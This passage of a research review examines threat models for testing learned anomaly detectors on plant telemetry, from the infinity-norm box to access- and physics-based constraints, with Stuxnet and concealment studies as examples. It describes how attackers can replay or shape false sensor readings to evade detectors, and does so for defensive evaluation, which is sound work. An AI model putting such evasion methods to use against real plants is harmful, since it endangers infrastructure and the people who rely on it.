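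The box is a poor match for this kind of attack. Suppose that both sensors normally agree and an alarm sounds when they differ by more than 2 cm. In a box with ε = 0.1, each sensor can be wrong by up to half a metre in either direction, and only about 4% of the combinations of errors avoid the alarm. Equal shifts of both sensors by one or two metres also avoid it, but they are outside the box.

If there are m meters and n unknown quantities in the state, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct some attack of this form. For the tank, that means controlling both sensors. Fewer meters are often enough. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker could usually put a chosen error into one chosen quantity by compromising ten meters.

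They also acknowledge obstacles. The attacker has to know the grid's current configuration, which changes often and is normally available only in control centres, and many of the meters are in protected places. Their linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. Defenders of the box can add that white-box tests assume a similarly well-informed attacker, and that the box does include the smaller attacks of the form Hc. Attackers may need less detailed knowledge in other systems. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues cite later research on water networks, in which attacks consistent with the conservation of water lasted for long periods and required only local knowledge of the targeted sensors.

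### Attacks that have to grow

For some systems, a large undetected error cannot stay within a fixed bound. *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who falsifies sensor readings while a residual detector checks each reading against a prediction. The attacker tries to make the controller's estimate as wrong as possible without causing more alarms than usual.

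Suppose an invented balancing machine has a tilt that grows by 10% at every step unless a motor corrects it, and a detector uses this rule to predict each reading. To match the predictions, an attacker's false tilt has to change as a real tilt would under the same motor commands, so the gap between the false tilt and the true one also grows by 10% a step. A gap that starts at 0.01 of the range exceeds 0.1 at the 25th step and 0.4 at the 39th. If the attacker holds the gap at 0.1 instead, every new reading differs from the prediction by about 0.01, which a sensitive detector may flag.

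Khazraei and colleagues conclude that effective attacks of this kind can't be bounded, and that standard robustness analysis therefore can't be used, because it assumes bounded disturbances. They trained neural networks to generate the false readings and demonstrated the attacks on an inverted pendulum, self-driving cars and drones.

The result applies to fewer systems than the conclusion suggests. In a linear system with a Kalman filter, a standard estimator that combines predictions with new readings, undetected errors can grow without limit only if the plant is unstable and the attacker controls every sensor that registers the unstable motion. Unlike the balancing machine, the water tank doesn't amplify an error. If its level reading is 10 cm too low and the flows are the same, the true and false levels rise together and stay 10 cm apart. Even for unstable systems, a bounded test can find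 serious faults, and Khazraei and colleagues cite earlier work in which small bounded changes drove learned controllers into unsafe states.

### Replayed readings at Natanz

The best-known use of replayed readings is in Stuxnet, malware aimed at the uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. According to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), an early version attacked the system that protected the centrifuges from excess gas pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so control-room screens and software alarms would have shown normal operation while the real pressure rose. Langner also thinks, though he is not certain, that the code changed the calibration of pressure sensors so that any pressure would count as normal.

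Many accounts wrongly attribute the replay to a later version of Stuxnet, which raised the speed of the centrifuges from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes. That version suspended the program that updated the stored speed instead of replaying anything, so a display would have kept showing the old value, which was off by a third of the normal speed. The evidence for both attacks comes from the code, which shows what the attackers intended, but Langner says the outcome at the plant is unclear.

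Nobody has reported a learned detector at Natanz, but one would have had difficulty detecting the attack. The perturbation was potentially large, yet the input was ordinary data. A model that receives the same 21 seconds of data whether the pressure is normal or dangerous can't distinguish the two, however robust its training. At most, it might detect that the noise repeats exactly.

Defenders of the box can reply that if no model could have given the right answer, the fault lies in the security of the data link, and a test of the model gains little by including such an attack. I think this reply works when the attacker replays every channel, but it is weaker when the attacker replays only some, because the others may contradict the recording. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) reports such a contradiction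 with a detector for the SWaT testbed that predicts each reading from earlier ones. When an attack made the water level change rapidly, reporting the original level as a constant still triggered an alarm, because it was inconsistent with the rest of the plant.

### Readings that no tank could produce

The critics' other complaint is that the box contains changes in level that the flow readings can't explain. With ε = 0.1, the level reading can be 0.5 m too high at 10:01 and 0.5 m too low at 10:02. If the true level is steady, the tank appears to have dropped by a metre. Over a floor area of 50 m², that is 50 m³ of water in one minute, or 3,000 m³/h. An apparent rise of a metre would need the same flow into the tank, which is thirty times the highest value the flow gauge can show. The same bound lets the gauge's reading move by only 10 m³/h, which accounts for about 3 mm of level a minute.

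Standard attacks tend to produce such flips. FGSM normally makes each of the 60 level readings in an hour either half a metre too high or half a metre too low. Only two of the 2⁶⁰ possible combinations have no flips, because the readings must be all too high or all too low. The attack therefore avoids impossible jumps in the tank level only if the gradient has the same sign for the whole hour.

Such inputs may be easy to detect. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues describe an attack that restricts PGD to physically consistent changes, because detectors that compare channels over time reject inconsistent ones as "ghost data".

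But "cannot occur" can refer to the physical process or to the reported data. A real tank can't lose 50 m³ in a minute, but an intruder who controls the level channel can send readings that show it did. If nothing else checks those readings and a learned detector accepts the drop as normal, the detector has failed, since detecting contradictions between channels is one of the main reasons to have it. If a simple mass-balance check runs before the detector, the same failure is harmless because the check catches the drop first.

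On/off channels are a stronger example for the critics. A pump signal that carries only 0 or 1 cannot carry a reading of 0.4, even if an attacker controls it. When the pump is off and ε = 0.4, the box contains every value up to 0.4 but excludes 1, the only false value an attacker could send.

### Attackers who hold only some channels

Most work on false data starts from which sensors the attacker can reach. Zizzo and colleagues let the attacker take over whole sensors and report anything through them, while the rest continued to send true readings. Under this L0 limit, the attacker tried to hide physical attacks from the SWaT detector.

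When the detector monitored 12 continuous sensors, the attacker needed to control 2.87 of them on average. When it monitored 26 sensors and actuators, including on/off devices, the average was 3.74. Controlling one flow sensor was enough to hide one of the attacks. These attackers knew everything about the detector and had an accurate model of the plant, so these results apply to a very capable opponent.

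Gradient attacks were also harder than they are on images, because the detector compares each reading with its own prediction, and a false reading changes both the next prediction and the value it has to match. A step meant to lower the alarm score could therefore raise it, and in one case the best step was opposite to the one the gradient indicated. Zizzo and colleagues so had to search for a suitable step size every time. A fixed-step attack inside the box could stall for the same reason and make a detector look more robust than it is.

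Limits on access make the box hard to defend as a threat model. An intruder who controls every channel can replay an ordinary day's data and has no need for a carefully computed change of 0.1. Zizzo and colleagues remark that defeating a detector "can be trivial" for someone who controls a large portion of its data. An intruder who controls only three channels can't produce most of the changes the box allows.

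The case is slightly overstated, because hiding is not always enough. If the same false readings reach both the detector and the plant's controller, the attacker has to get them past the detector and still make the controller do damage. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study of this situation in which the researchers found no effective attack, even with full knowledge of the detector and of future system states. An attacker who wants to steer a learned controller may also need to choose readings precisely, and a small, well-chosen change can then be more useful than replaying old readings.

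Defenders can also point out that attackers sometimes reach a large number of devices. Bhattacharjee and Das criticise researchers who treat only small numbers of compromised devices as realistic. One break-in at a shared gateway affects many streams. In 2009 and 2010, insiders and maintenance staff altered thousands of smart meters in Puerto Rico with equipment that cost only $400. But someone who wants a lower electricity bill has little reason to keep each false reading within ε of the truth.

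### Nobody compares the two readings

The intuitive justification for small changes in image research was that a person might look at the picture, so the attacker had to keep it looking the same. With telemetry, an operator who sees a level of 3.2 m on a screen can't tell that it should be 3.6 m, because the true reading isn't there for comparison. Zizzo and colleagues describe their false readings as visible, and say that human perception has less relevance outside images. An attacker on a plant has to send readings that look plausible, which is a different requirement from staying close to true readings that nobody will see.

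Gilmer and colleagues doubted the justification even for images. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Knocking over a stop sign is an easier way to attack a self-driving car than computing an invisible pattern for the sign.

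The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer, but for most images it's a large perturbation in any of the usual norms. Similarly, a short delay in telemetry can look harmless on a chart but change an on/off channel by its entire range.

Defenders of the box reply that it does more than model what people can see. Gilmer and colleagues explain that it also lets researchers label new test inputs. If a change is too small to alter the correct answer, the altered input keeps the original label, and nobody has to examine it. They add that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the box as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. (Goodfellow is an author of both papers.) This is a reasonable defence of the box as a research tool, but in telemetry, even a small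 change near an alarm threshold can alter the correct label.

### What attackers are known to do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that actual attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial attacks. At a conference in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues said that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

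Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their own expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues explain such findings by arguing that an attacker picks the cheapest method that works.

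The easiest attack may involve no perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can wait for an input that the model gets wrong by itself. Defences that reduce ordinary accuracy make such inputs more common, so they advise readers to assume that these defences make a system less secure. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors in a separate passage. In his view, security depends less on the number of errors than on whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them, and FGSM very reliably finds errors in most undefended models. Which view applies to a plant depends on whether the intruder can wait for the model to make an error or has to act at a chosen time.

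The lack of known cases is limited evidence. Incident databases contain only what someone noticed and reported, and an attack that evades a detector is harder to notice. Apruzzese and colleagues closed their talk by saying they could not yet prove their claim. Phishing pages also differ greatly from pump stations, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

Another reply is that an attacker can search the box without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. This works only if the attacker gets some response from the system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that real attackers of network intrusion detection systems have no access to gradients and that outsiders are not meant to query the system. It considers simple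 blind changes, which need neither gradients nor queries, the most practical attacks.

The attackers behind Stuxnet probably knew their target better than any others discussed here. Their pressure attack required a detailed understanding of the plant's sensors and controllers, and they concealed it by replaying recordings of ordinary readings. This shows what skilled intruders did against fixed alarm rules and human operators, but not what they would do against a learned detector that could recognize replayed readings.

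## The case for building the threat model from access, physics and detection

Researchers who want to replace the infinity-norm box start from what an attacker can access in a particular system. Someone who breaks into a substation, for example, can rewrite only the readings that pass through it. The researchers then exclude false readings that would contradict the physical process or set off an alarm. A model has to withstand all the remaining false readings, whether they differ from the true values by a thousandth of a channel's range or by the full range.

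### A perturbation set for the tank

Suppose an intruder controls the tank's level channel but not its inflow or pump channel, and the pump removes 60 m³/h whenever it runs. Let L′ₜ be the reported level in metres at minute t, qₜ the inflow in m³/h and pₜ the pump reading. With a floor area of 50 m² and 60 minutes in an hour, the water balance predicts that the level will change over one minute by

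gₜ = (qₜ − 60pₜ) / 3000

Five constraints then define the false readings the intruder can use.

| Constraint | Formula | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Inflow and pump readings stay true | The intruder can't reach them |
| Range | L′ₜ between 0 and 5 | The sensor shows nothing else |
| Change per minute | L′ₜ − L′ₜ₋₁ within ±0.043 | Full inflow adds 3.3 cm, and two sensor errors add 1 cm |
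| Water balance | L′ₜ − L′ₜ₋₁ − gₜ within ±0.010 | Two level readings can each be 5 mm out |
| Detection | L′ₜ − L′ₜ₋₆₀ − (sum of g over the hour) within ±0.020 | A larger gap triggers the alarm |

The last row describes a hypothetical residual detector that compares each level reading with the one from an hour earlier plus the net flow since then. Even without tampering, sensor error can make these values differ by up to 2 cm (1 cm from the two level readings and 1 cm from the flow gauge), so a threshold below 2 cm would cause false alarms.

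If the honest readings happen to be exact, the intruder's error can reach 2 cm in the first hour and can grow by another 2 cm in each later hour. The drift of 10 cm an hour from the earlier example would set off this alarm after about 12 minutes. A patient attacker can still go a long way:

| Time since the attack began | Largest level error in the constraint set | Box, ε = 0.1 | Box, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
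| 1 hour | 2 cm | 50 cm | 2 m |
| 25 hours | 50 cm | 50 cm | 2 m |
| 100 hours | 2 m | 50 cm | 2 m |
| 200 hours | 4 m | 50 cm | 2 m |

In the first hour, the smaller box allows 25 times as much error in the level as the intruder can produce, and also allows changes to two channels the intruder doesn't control. After 25 hours, it starts to exclude errors the intruder can produce.

Access makes the biggest difference. If the intruder also controls the inflow channel, they can report no inflow and a steady level of 3.0 m while 60 m³/h enters the tank and the pump is off. Both false readings agree with the water balance, so the detector does not trigger. The error grows by 2 cm a minute instead of 2 cm an hour, and the water reaches the 4.5 m alarm level after 75 minutes.

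Some studies use only the first constraints in this list. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), which studies models of nuclear cooling systems, lets the attacker change at most 10 of 102 inputs and keeps each false value within the range of the training data. It argues that such sparse changes would probably also pass checks across channels. That argument doesn't hold for the tank, where a single false level of 1.0 m is within range but contradicts a reading of 3.0 m a minute earlier.

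### Adversarial regression

Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined limits on access, size and detectability in one optimisation problem. For each monitored sensor s, their detector has a learned model fₛ that predicts the reading from all the other sensors' readings, x′₋ₛ. The attacker knows the whole system and wants to push the reading of a critical sensor as low or as high as possible, subject to three constraints:

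|x′ₛ − fₛ(x′₋ₛ)| ≤ τₛ for every monitored sensor

|x′ₛ − xₛ| ≤ ηₛ for every sensor

number of altered sensors ≤ B

The first constraint requires that the change trigger no alarm. This is stricter than it looks, because a false reading also changes the predictions for other sensors and can make an unaltered sensor appear faulty. The second constraint limits the change to each sensor, for instance because a separate alarm monitors it. An infinite ηₛ removes that limit. The ordinary box is the special case in which there are no detectors, B covers all the sensors and every normalised channel has the same η.

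Ghafouri and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time, and none can unless P equals NP. But the proof uses a contrived detector whose predictions encode a hard puzzle about graphs, so it offers no protection to a particular plant. It matters more to testers, because a search that takes shortcuts gives only a lower limit on the damage. (Finding the exact worst case for a typical neural network inside a box is NP-hard too.)

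When the detectors are linear, a standard solver can handle the problem, using a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker alters each sensor. For neural detectors, Ghafouri and colleagues replace each network with a linear approximation around the current readings and solve for a small step. They then check the result against the real networks and halve the step if it would trigger an alarm.

The test used a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee-Eastman process, with 41 measured outputs and five critical sensors. In one scenario, false readings drove the reactor's pressure past its safety limit of 3,000 kPa within two hours. The neural detectors predicted the readings more accurately than linear regression did, yet they often let the attacker move a critical reading further.

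The thresholds τₛ are part of the threat model, so a defender can shrink the attacker's set by changing them, which a fixed ε doesn't allow. Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the threshold for the sensor an attack could distort most, raised it for the sensor an attack could distort least, then recomputed the attack and repeated these steps. For the linear detectors, this significantly reduced the worst attack's impact without increasing the total number of false alarms.

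### Hiding an attack with a few sensors

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) uses the number of sensors the attacker controls as its main constraint. The attack targets an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces new ones badly. The attacker has already disturbed the physical process and has to send readings that hide the disturbance.

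They compared replay with two other methods. In one, an attacker with full knowledge repeatedly finds the sensor that the autoencoder reproduces worst and tries other values from that sensor's normal range. In the other, the attacker doesn't know the detector but trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal data and uses it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

The tests used BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensors, and an 82-sensor part of WADI, a real water-distribution testbed. The measure was recall, the share of time steps under attack that the detector flags, so lower recall means better concealment.

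| Concealment method | BATADAL, all sensors | BATADAL, one controller's sensors | WADI, all sensors | WADI, one controller's sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Full knowledge | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Learned | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Critics of the infinity-norm box point out that an attacker who controls everything has no reason to use anything more sophisticated than replay. On WADI, replay becomes nearly useless when the attacker controls only one controller's sensors, while an attacker with full knowledge does almost as well as before. Four of the 82 sensors were enough to reduce recall to 0.12. A tester who ignored access would not learn which of these attacks to worry about.

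Replay can lower a detector's recall even when the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors, so Erba and colleagues generalize too far when they conclude that it fails below that level because the replayed readings contradict the honest ones. In one of their BATADAL experiments, recall rose above 0.60 unless the attacker replayed at least 40 of the 43 sensors, but in their table, replaying one controller's sensors lowered it to 0.36.

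They also tried the methods on the live testbed, this time with control of all the sensors. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when they were not concealed and none when they were. The learned method needed about 5 milliseconds to produce each set of false readings, well within the sampling interval.

A learned generator can still break exact physical relations, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, object. They write the relations as linear equations instead. Suppose a main pipe splits into two branches and the attacker controls all three flow meters. Any changes to the readings must satisfy

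δ_main = δ_A + δ_B

The attack software follows the gradient for the two branches and computes the change for the main pipe from the branch changes, so every step satisfies the equation. This takes much less computation than searching for the nearest permitted point.

In the most realistic scenario that Li and colleagues consider, the attacker can't access the model and can see and change only the sensors they have compromised. The attacker therefore looks for a perturbation that works across many plausible values of the readings they can't see. Li and colleagues report that these attacks still significantly reduced detection accuracy in simulations of a power grid and a water-treatment system.

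### The alarm as the bound

A more radical proposal measures a perturbation by how much evidence it gives the detector. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, define a margin, the least evidence an attacker must reveal for each unit of harm to a particular decision. For small changes b to the channels the attacker holds, it is

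Γ = min ‖Jb‖ over all b with u·b = 1

Here J describes how the detector's residuals respond to b, and u how the decision responds.

In the tank with two level sensors, suppose the detector checks the difference between the readings and the controller uses their average. An attacker who controls only one sensor has to create a 20 cm difference to move the average by 10 cm, so the margin is 2. An attacker who controls both can shift the readings together without creating any difference, so the margin is 0 and the attack goes undetected.

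On data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 channels, one of their detectors caught 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. But it was blind to small changes in 64.7% of the audited combinations of one to four compromised channels and a decision about the rig's condition. A detector that used all the residual information had no such blind spots. For one fixed pair of channels, the margin varied by a factor of more than 400 between four decisions, so detectability depends on the decision as well as on the detector.

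Attacks that followed the decision's gradient set off the alarm in about 98% of cases, but attacks that took the detector into account did so in about 49%. A gradient search that ignores the detector therefore mostly finds changes that would alert an operator. The margin was no better than gradient size for choosing which sensors to audit. Ranking by either one found a median of four real failures in ten checks, compared with none for a random order. A low margin also doesn't prove that an undetected attack exists, because it describes only small changes.

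Physical constraints can limit the attacker further. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues let an attacker alter a limited number of Melbourne's pedestrian counters, provided that each reports a plausible whole number and the combined alarm score stays below its threshold. Adding a check that pedestrians don't appear or vanish at junctions reduced the worst undetected error by 54% with one compromised counter and by 19% with a third of the counters compromised. When a graph of distances between counters replaced the street map, the reduction was only 9%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the conservation law.

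A learned detector may not check whether readings are physically plausible. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested four published anomaly detectors with false signals that violated physical properties of the system, and three of them were vulnerable. In some cases, even a constant reading reduced recall to zero. A human operator could have noticed these signals. A tester should exclude them only if a person or another check would notice them before they do harm.

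### Attacks and rules learned from recordings

An attacker may not need to know the plant and its alarm thresholds, as the formal sets seem to require. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) describes an attack generator that learned only from recordings of normal driving. Its training rewarded false readings that were far from the truth but consistent with the recorded behaviour of the other sensors.

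In simulation, the attack pushed a car 2.51 m off its path, well outside a lane corridor that extends 0.9 m to each side, while a residual detector's alarm rate stayed normal. Two detectors that monitored only the compromised channel caught 0.1% of the attack. Three that compared channels caught between 23% and 28%, which supports including relations between channels in the threat model.

ud din and colleagues also prove a result for linear systems that explains the tank's slow drift. If a plant neither amplifies nor corrects an error, a small constant shift in the residual makes the error grow steadily.

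Defenders can write down expected behaviour as logical rules instead of equations. For the tank, a rule might say that when inflow is above 60 m³/h and the pump is off, the level must rise within ten minutes. *LOGIC-DIFF* (An, Stankovic and Ma, 2026) uses rules about ranges, smoothness, delays and relations between channels to repair a forecaster's input and then refine its output. On traffic and air-quality data, replayed readings raised the mean squared error of an unprotected forecaster from 0.154 to 0.538. With LOGIC-DIFF, the error under replay was 0.207.

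Another attack adjusted its inputs to satisfy the rules after each gradient step. It raised the unprotected forecaster's error to 0.322, compared with 0.325 for a strong gradient attack with the same L2 limit but no rules, so the rules excluded few of the damaging inputs. I take this as a warning that loose constraints can make a threat model look more realistic without changing the result much.

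### Learned sets and other distances

Some real changes are too complicated for anyone to write down as constraints. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, propose learning the set from pairs of examples, each consisting of an original and a perturbed version. A generator g takes an input x and a short list of control values z, and produces a perturbed input. The set is everything it can produce with small control values:

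S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

The norm still applies, but to the controls instead of the readings. A hand-written generator for the tank could add a drift of z centimetres an hour to the level, with z between −2 and 2. One number would then determine all 60 false readings in an hour, and they could never jump up and down by a metre.

Wong and Kolter give two tests for a learned perturbation set. It should contain a close match for each real perturbation, and real perturbations should be likely under it. The first test is not enough alone, because a set containing every possible input would pass. Wong and Kolter concede that learned sets lack the mathematical rigour of norm balls, but they used learned sets to train image models with certified robustness to lighting changes within the learned set.

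The pairs are hard to find for telemetry. A plant could record a worn sensor beside a new one, or stage attacks on a testbed, but few operators have true and falsified versions of the same readings from real intrusions. The learned set would describe the faults and attacks already recorded, and may not cover what a new attacker does.

Other researchers keep a single distance but replace the norm. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022) uses a measure that stretches or compresses the time axis to line up two series before adding up their differences. If the true pump readings are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the reported ones are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, the infinity norm of the change is 1, the largest possible, but the warped distance is 0. The paper argues that norm-bounded changes to a time series can alter its correct label. *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series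 Domain* (2022) describes such norms as unsuitable for data with fast oscillations and sharp peaks. *TSFool* (2022) uses time warping to compare its attack's distortion with PGD's.

A warped distance suits tasks such as recognising a heartbeat, where a slight delay doesn't change the answer. It is riskier for control, because a late report that a pump has started can matter a great deal. It also ignores which channels an attacker controls.

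### Costs and replies

A threat model that includes the alarm has to be revised when the alarm changes. If engineers raise the tank's threshold from 2 cm to 4 cm, the intruder's error can grow twice as fast and the old test result no longer applies. Advocates can reply that the real risk has changed too, so the result ought to change. A tester who wants a result that still applies after the alarm changes can drop the detection constraint and keep the other four. The intruder's error could then grow by 1 cm a minute, which makes the test harsher, but the result depends only on the plant and the intruder's access.

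Results also become hard to compare when each study limits the attacker differently. Ghafouri and colleagues limit the attacker to B sensors in a chemical plant, Erba and colleagues to one controller in a water network, and Li and colleagues to 10, 13 or 15 of 46 measurements in a power grid. These results can't be used to rank models. A shared ε seems to make comparison easier, although ε = 0.1 means different physical changes under different scaling methods.

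Researchers can standardise the procedure for constructing disturbances instead of the set of allowed disturbances. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium-cooling facility, constructing the disturbances in the same way for both and fixing the false-alarm rate. In the simulation, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the classical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances at one severity level. Detection rates were lower on the real plant, and the drop varied by detector and disturbance. The common procedure made the comparison fair, but performance on one system didn't predict performance on the other.

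Certification does become harder, as opponents say. An attacker can choose four of WADI's 82 sensors in about 1.75 million ways, and a proof has to cover all of them. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues found only one guarantee in the related literature, and it uses a time-alignment distance instead of a physical law.

The problem is smaller when an attacker can alter only the sensors wired to a controller they have taken over. WADI has three controllers, so taking over one gives the attacker one of three possible sets of sensors. Once the channels are fixed, the tank's constraints are all linear, which current verification tools can handle. A tester can also certify a simpler set that contains the real one. In the first hour of the tank attack, every false level is within 2 cm of the true level, so a proof for all levels in that range covers every false level the constraints allow.

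The objection about access seems to me the most serious, because a wrong guess about the attacker can make a careful test useless. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack that changes when network messages arrive but not their values, which is outside the access that Erba and colleagues assume. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) concerns contaminated training data and notes that most earlier work in this area studied only how attackers evade a trained detector. An intruder who corrupts the training data could teach the detector to accept false readings before anyone tests its live inputs.

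The infinity-norm box doesn't cover these attackers either, except where their changes are small. Its advantage is that nobody has to guess which channels the intruder controls. Supporters of specific threat models can recover some of that generality by testing several levels of access, as Erba and colleagues did, but they can't list every route into a plant.

Researchers can also use both approaches, choosing between them according to what they know about each system. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) uses an infinity-norm ball for a data set that comes without a map of the grid, and describes the ball as an approximation that doesn't enforce the grid's physics. For a second testbed with a known model, the paper recomputes the attacked measurements through the power-flow equations, so that each set of false readings corresponds to a state the modelled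 grid could be in.

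## Where the range 0.1 to 0.4 came from

Bounds of 0.1 to 0.4 were common in research on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, before they appeared in tests on sensor data. The evidence that sensor researchers took their bounds from MNIST is largely circumstantial. MNIST tolerates such large changes because almost every pixel is either ink or blank paper, whereas most sensor channels are not divided between two extremes in this way.

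### Three bounds in one paper

Goodfellow and colleagues used three values of ε in the paper that introduced FGSM. The smallest, 0.007, was much smaller than the other two and was used for a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection. That value matches the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network has converted the pixels to its own scale, so it follows from their argument about the precision of instruments.

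| Images | ε | Model | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | Shallow classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | 0.25 | Neural network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | Neural network | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Random guessing among ten digits is wrong 90% of the time, so the shallow classifier did worse than chance under attack.

MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a change of 0.25 is easy to see. In a footnote, Goodfellow and colleagues defend a change of this size by describing the images as "essentially binary", since each pixel roughly records ink or no ink. They conclude that a classifier should handle changes of up to 0.25 in either direction, a range of width 0.5, and add that people can easily read the altered digits. This argument is reasonable for scanned digits, but it doesn't apply to a tank level, because the sensor is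 there to measure the values between empty and full.

The bound of 0.1 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, is on a different scale. Preprocessing gave the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the range. The footnote to this result describes the preprocessing but gives no reason for the bound.

### How 0.3 became a standard

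Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their MNIST network at ε = 0.3 without explaining the choice. They say only that, for images, the allowed perturbations should capture how similar two pictures look, and they leave better measures of similarity to future research.

Their network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly after ordinary training, but FGSM at this bound cut this to 6.4%. After adversarial training, it still classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack they tried, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Its accuracy fell sharply at bounds slightly above 0.3. For CIFAR-10 they used a much smaller bound, 8/255 (roughly 0.03), and PGD still reduced accuracy to 45.8%.

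Mądry and colleagues published their code and challenged other researchers to break their networks. This probably did more than any argument to establish 0.3, because new attacks and defences had to use the same bound to be comparable with theirs. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, still treated the Mądry defence as the leading one. By then a newer attack had lowered its accuracy at 0.3 only slightly, to 88.79%.

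### Rounding as a defence

A much simpler way to resist large perturbations on MNIST is to round every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a blank pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower a fully inked pixel from 1 to 0.7, and rounding restores the original value in both cases. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, rounding would undo every perturbation smaller than 0.5.

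Real MNIST images contain a little grey. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can change the rounded value of a pixel only if its true value lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Only about 6% of the pixels in an average image (47 out of 784) fall in that range, and more than 80% are exactly 0 or 1. For any bound up to 0.3, an attack therefore changes at most about 6% of the pixels in the rounded image, on average. Above 0.5 no defence can work because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker can turn any digit into a uniformly grey square.

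In the water tank, only the pump channel resembles an MNIST pixel. Rounding turns a false pump reading of 0.4 back into 0. Rounding the scaled level would preserve only whether the tank was more or less than half full, which is useless for an alarm at 4.5 m.

Adversarial training can lead a network to learn something like rounding. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters rescaled the image and set every pixel below a cut-off to zero, so small changes to blank pixels had no effect. But when they built such features into a network by hand and did not train it adversarially, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

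Schott and colleagues measured how much rounding contributes. They attacked several MNIST models with many methods, including some that don't use gradients, because rounding makes gradients useless to an attacker. Their own model learns what each digit looks like and chooses the digit that best explains the image. The median in the table is the perturbation size at which half of the test images fool the model.

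| Model | Accuracy at ε = 0.3 | Median, infinity norm | Median, L2 | Median, L0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 0.08 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 64% | 0.34 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 88% | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Schott and colleagues' model | 8% | 0.23 | 2.3 | 22 |
| Schott and colleagues' model with rounding | 77% | 0.44 | 1.3 | 36 |

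Rounding raised the ordinary network's result from 0% to 64% at the standard bound. It also accounts for most of the rise from 8% to 77% in the last two rows, although the rounded version adds a small adjustment for each digit.

Schott and colleagues say that Mądry and colleagues' defence performs not much better than rounding. Both have a median of 0.34, but at ε = 0.3 the defence is ahead by 24 percentage points. The two results differ because the defence's accuracy falls sharply just above the bound used in training. Schott and colleagues note that their own rounded model would have ranked first in a test at 0.35, so the choice of 0.3 determined which defence looked best.

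The defence was weak outside the infinity norm. Changing four pixels was typically enough to fool it, compared with nine for the ordinary network, and it resisted L2 attacks only slightly better than the ordinary network did. This suggests it would protect telemetry poorly against an intruder who takes over a few sensors and changes their values by a large amount.

### Proofs at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4

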